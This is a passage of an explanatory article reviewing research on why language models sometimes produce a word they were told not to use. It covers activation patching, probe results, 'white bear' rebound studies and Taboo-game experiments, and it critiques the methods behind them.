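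$$P_0=\sum_{v} P(v\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{the word ends}\mid\text{prompt},v)$$

The sum covers the spellings $v$ of the word, with and without capitals or a leading space. The second factor ensures that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". $P_1$ is the same probability after the prompt adds "Do not use the word" and names the answer. Rana then sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban in place:

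| $P_0$ | Prompts | Answers with the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 or more | 903 | 44% |

Banning a word fails most often when the word is the obvious answer. Even then, the ban considerably reduces how often the word appears, since most answers would otherwise contain it. The ban's effect also varies widely between prompts with the same $P_0$.

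A prompt counts as a failure if the model, always picking its most likely next token, includes the forbidden word in its answer despite the ban. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The ban raised the word's probability ($P_1 > P_0$) in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about 170 and 240 prompts. The model therefore often avoided the word even when the ban had made it more likely.

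These percentages don't measure how often mentioning the word caused a failure. A failure requires a high $P_1$, which makes $P_1 > P_0$ more likely, so part of the gap follows from the definition of failure. The count also includes tiny rises, some of which could be numerical noise. When Rana ran the same prompt in different batches, the next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003.

When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes. The average over all these prompts was a rise of less than one percentage point. When $P_0$ was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, or about 0.56 overall. Naming the word can therefore make it much more likely on a few prompts where it was unlikely to begin with. But 70% of all failures had a $P_0$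 of at least 0.8, and these usually occurred because the ban lowered the probability too little.

Attention doesn't explain when the model uses a word it was told to avoid. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

### Restoring the state without the ban

Rana used activation patching to find where the ban takes effect. In 250 prompts, half of them failures, the patch replaced the residual stream at the position where the answer begins with its value from the run without the ban. Each patch changed the state after a single layer, and the table shows how the probability of the forbidden word's first token changed:

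| Patched after layer | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18 or 19 | between −0.01 and 0 | between +0.01 and +0.03 |
| 20 to 23 | between −0.14 and −0.05 | between +0.01 and +0.06 |
| 24 or 25 | between −0.15 and −0.14 | between +0.02 and +0.07 |
| 26 or 27 | between −0.14 and −0.11 | between +0.24 and +0.38 |

The largest increase, +0.38, comes from patching layer 27. This is the last layer, so the patch replaces the final state and makes the model's next-token probabilities exactly what they would have been without the ban. The increase is therefore the amount by which the ban had lowered the probability, and we learn little about the mechanism from it.

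When the model successfully avoided the word, a patch after layer 25 changed little, presumably because the last two layers could still use information about the ban from earlier positions to lower the word's probability again. Much of the suppression therefore seems to happen in those two layers. When the model failed to avoid the word, the additional support for it was already in the state by layer 24.

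The negative numbers mean that, in the patched failures, the ban had on average made the word more likely. This isn't typical of failures. Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from the five ranges of $P_0$, so only about a fifth of the patched failures had a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all failures. In that range the ban usually lowers the word's probability even when it fails, so restoring the state without the ban should raise it.

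Rana also calculated what the last layer adds directly to the forbidden word's logit when $P_0$ is at least 0.8. Under the ban, the feed-forward part added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Most of the difference comes from the feed-forward part, which promotes the word more strongly in failures. These figures cover only the forbidden word's logit, and the layer may also have promoted competing words.

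### Polar bears in the Arctic

People who try not to think of a white bear may find the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 concepts and prompts like "Describe an arctic environment." They added a request to include the concept, a ban on it, a ban on something unrelated such as flowers, or nothing. They then measured how close in meaning each output was to the concept:

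| Added to the prompt | Average similarity | Outputs that name the concept | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| "Include white bear in the description" | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| "Do not mention white bear" | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| "Do not mention flowers" | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

In matched pairs, outputs were on average 0.012 closer to the concept when the model was told to avoid it than when no instruction was added. Asking for the concept had ten times this effect. The standardised effect size of the ban, $d$, is 0.23. If the differences are normally distributed, the output under the ban is closer to the concept in about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

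The result reverses when the comparison is with the unrelated ban: outputs were 0.0115 further from white bears when the prompt banned white bears than when it banned something else. Because both prompts contain a ban, this is the better test of whether naming the concept backfires, and it suggests that the ban on white bears worked.

However, the 0% in the table may overstate how well the ban worked. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded from their analysis of the bans any outputs that named the forbidden concept, and 33 of the 408 outputs are missing. If they removed all 33 for this reason, the model named the concept in 8% of cases, not much below the 10% without a ban. The exclusion also affects both similarity comparisons, because the rows without a ban on the concept still include outputs that name it. Removing those outputs would probably widen the gap in the first comparison and narrow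 or reverse the gap in the second.

Probes could also recover the concept from the model's activations when the model was told to avoid it. At the tokens associated with the concept, the average probe score after layer 4 was 0.88 with the ban and 0.07 with nothing added. But the score with the ban was already 0.80 at layer 0, before any attention head had run, so the probe could largely recognise the words from their embeddings.

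The result at the last token of the prompt may also depend on wording. After layer 3, the score there was 0.67 with the ban and 0.37 with the request to include the concept. The higher score under the ban could be a white bear effect, but the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so early layers may just have passed on information from the nearest words. The score under the ban fell in later layers.

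Indirect bans, such as one forbidding "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", are a better test because they don't name the concept. Averaged over layers, the probe score was 0.14 with nothing added, 0.55 for indirect bans and 0.77 when the prompt asked for the concept. The ranking was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. A model has to represent what the description refers to to follow the instruction, so a score above the baseline isn't a sign of failure. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the concept persists under a ban, but generally less strongly than when the prompt asks for it. They didn't change the representation during a run, so we don't know whether it caused the small shift in the outputs.

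### Filler between the ban and the test

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger effect in nine models, from GPT-2 small to GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts name a topic, forbid a related word and then add up to 1,024 tokens of filler, which is related text, grammatical text with almost no content, or repetition. For example, a prompt about farm animals forbids "sheep" and then discusses cows and pigs.

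They recorded the probability of the forbidden word after the filler and compared it with the average for the longest fillers, where they assume that the ban has worn off:

$$\Delta = \log_2 p(\text{word after this filler}) - \text{average of } \log_2 p(\text{word after the longest fillers})$$

A positive value counts as "rebound". All the models except GPT-OSS-20B showed clear rebound, usually strongest with related text.

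However, both sides of this comparison contain the ban. A language model is often more likely to repeat a recent word than one from a thousand tokens earlier, whether or not the prompt forbids the word. The measure therefore can't separate the effect of "do not mention sheep" from the effect of the word "sheep" appearing recently. Replacing the ban with a neutral sentence about sheep, followed by the same filler, would separate them.

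The effect also faded quickly, falling to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler. This conflicts with the claim in the abstract of *Don't Think of the White Bear* that longer filler intensifies rebound. Another published version of the paper omits that claim from its abstract.

Mann and colleagues measured the probabilities of words, not how often they appeared in generated text, and several of their models had no training in following instructions. A rise of 10 bits multiplies a probability by about 1,000, but a word that starts at one in ten million would still reach only one in ten thousand. So the results don't show how often a model would use a banned word.

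They also disabled attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound, and the heads that amplified it most strongly were mainly in layers 12–17. These could be ordinary heads that copy recent words in any text, so this experiment also needs the neutral sentence about sheep as a control.

### Active inside, absent from the output

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models give a clearer example of a model representing a concept without expressing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters asked a model to write a given sentence and either to think or not to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums. They compared a vector for that concept with the model's internal states as it wrote.

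The match was weaker after "don't think" than after "think", but in most models it was still above the level for unrelated concepts. In Claude Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the match fell back to that level by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed higher. When the prompt contained only a remark, such as "I don't often think about" the word, the negative and positive versions differed less or not at all. The models were therefore responding to the instruction and not just to a negative phrase. The task was easy, though, because nothing in the sentence made the model likely to write about aquariums.

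The party game Taboo is harder, because the forbidden words are the ones a player would naturally use to describe the target. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 194 Italian cards. On this task, naming the forbidden words in the prompt prevented far more violations than it caused. Gemma-3-4B followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions without the list of forbidden words and in 91% with it. For gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, the list raised the share from 25% to 72%, and with reasoning the model reached 97%.

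Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the words inside Gemma without naming them in the prompt. They steered away from the sparse autoencoder latent most active on each forbidden word, but only 56% of the descriptions followed the rules. The target was easier to guess from the steered descriptions. It was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses in 21% of cases, compared with 11% when the prompt listed the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering leaves more of the useful associations intact, but the steered descriptions also contained more forbidden words, which are good clues to the target.

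Rana suggests banning the forbidden word's category instead of naming the word, for example with "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but hasn't tested this. The prompt would no longer contain " Paris", so it couldn't prime the model by naming it. But suppression heads like those in Llama-2 would not have the forbidden word to attend to, and the model would have to recognise that Paris is a city.
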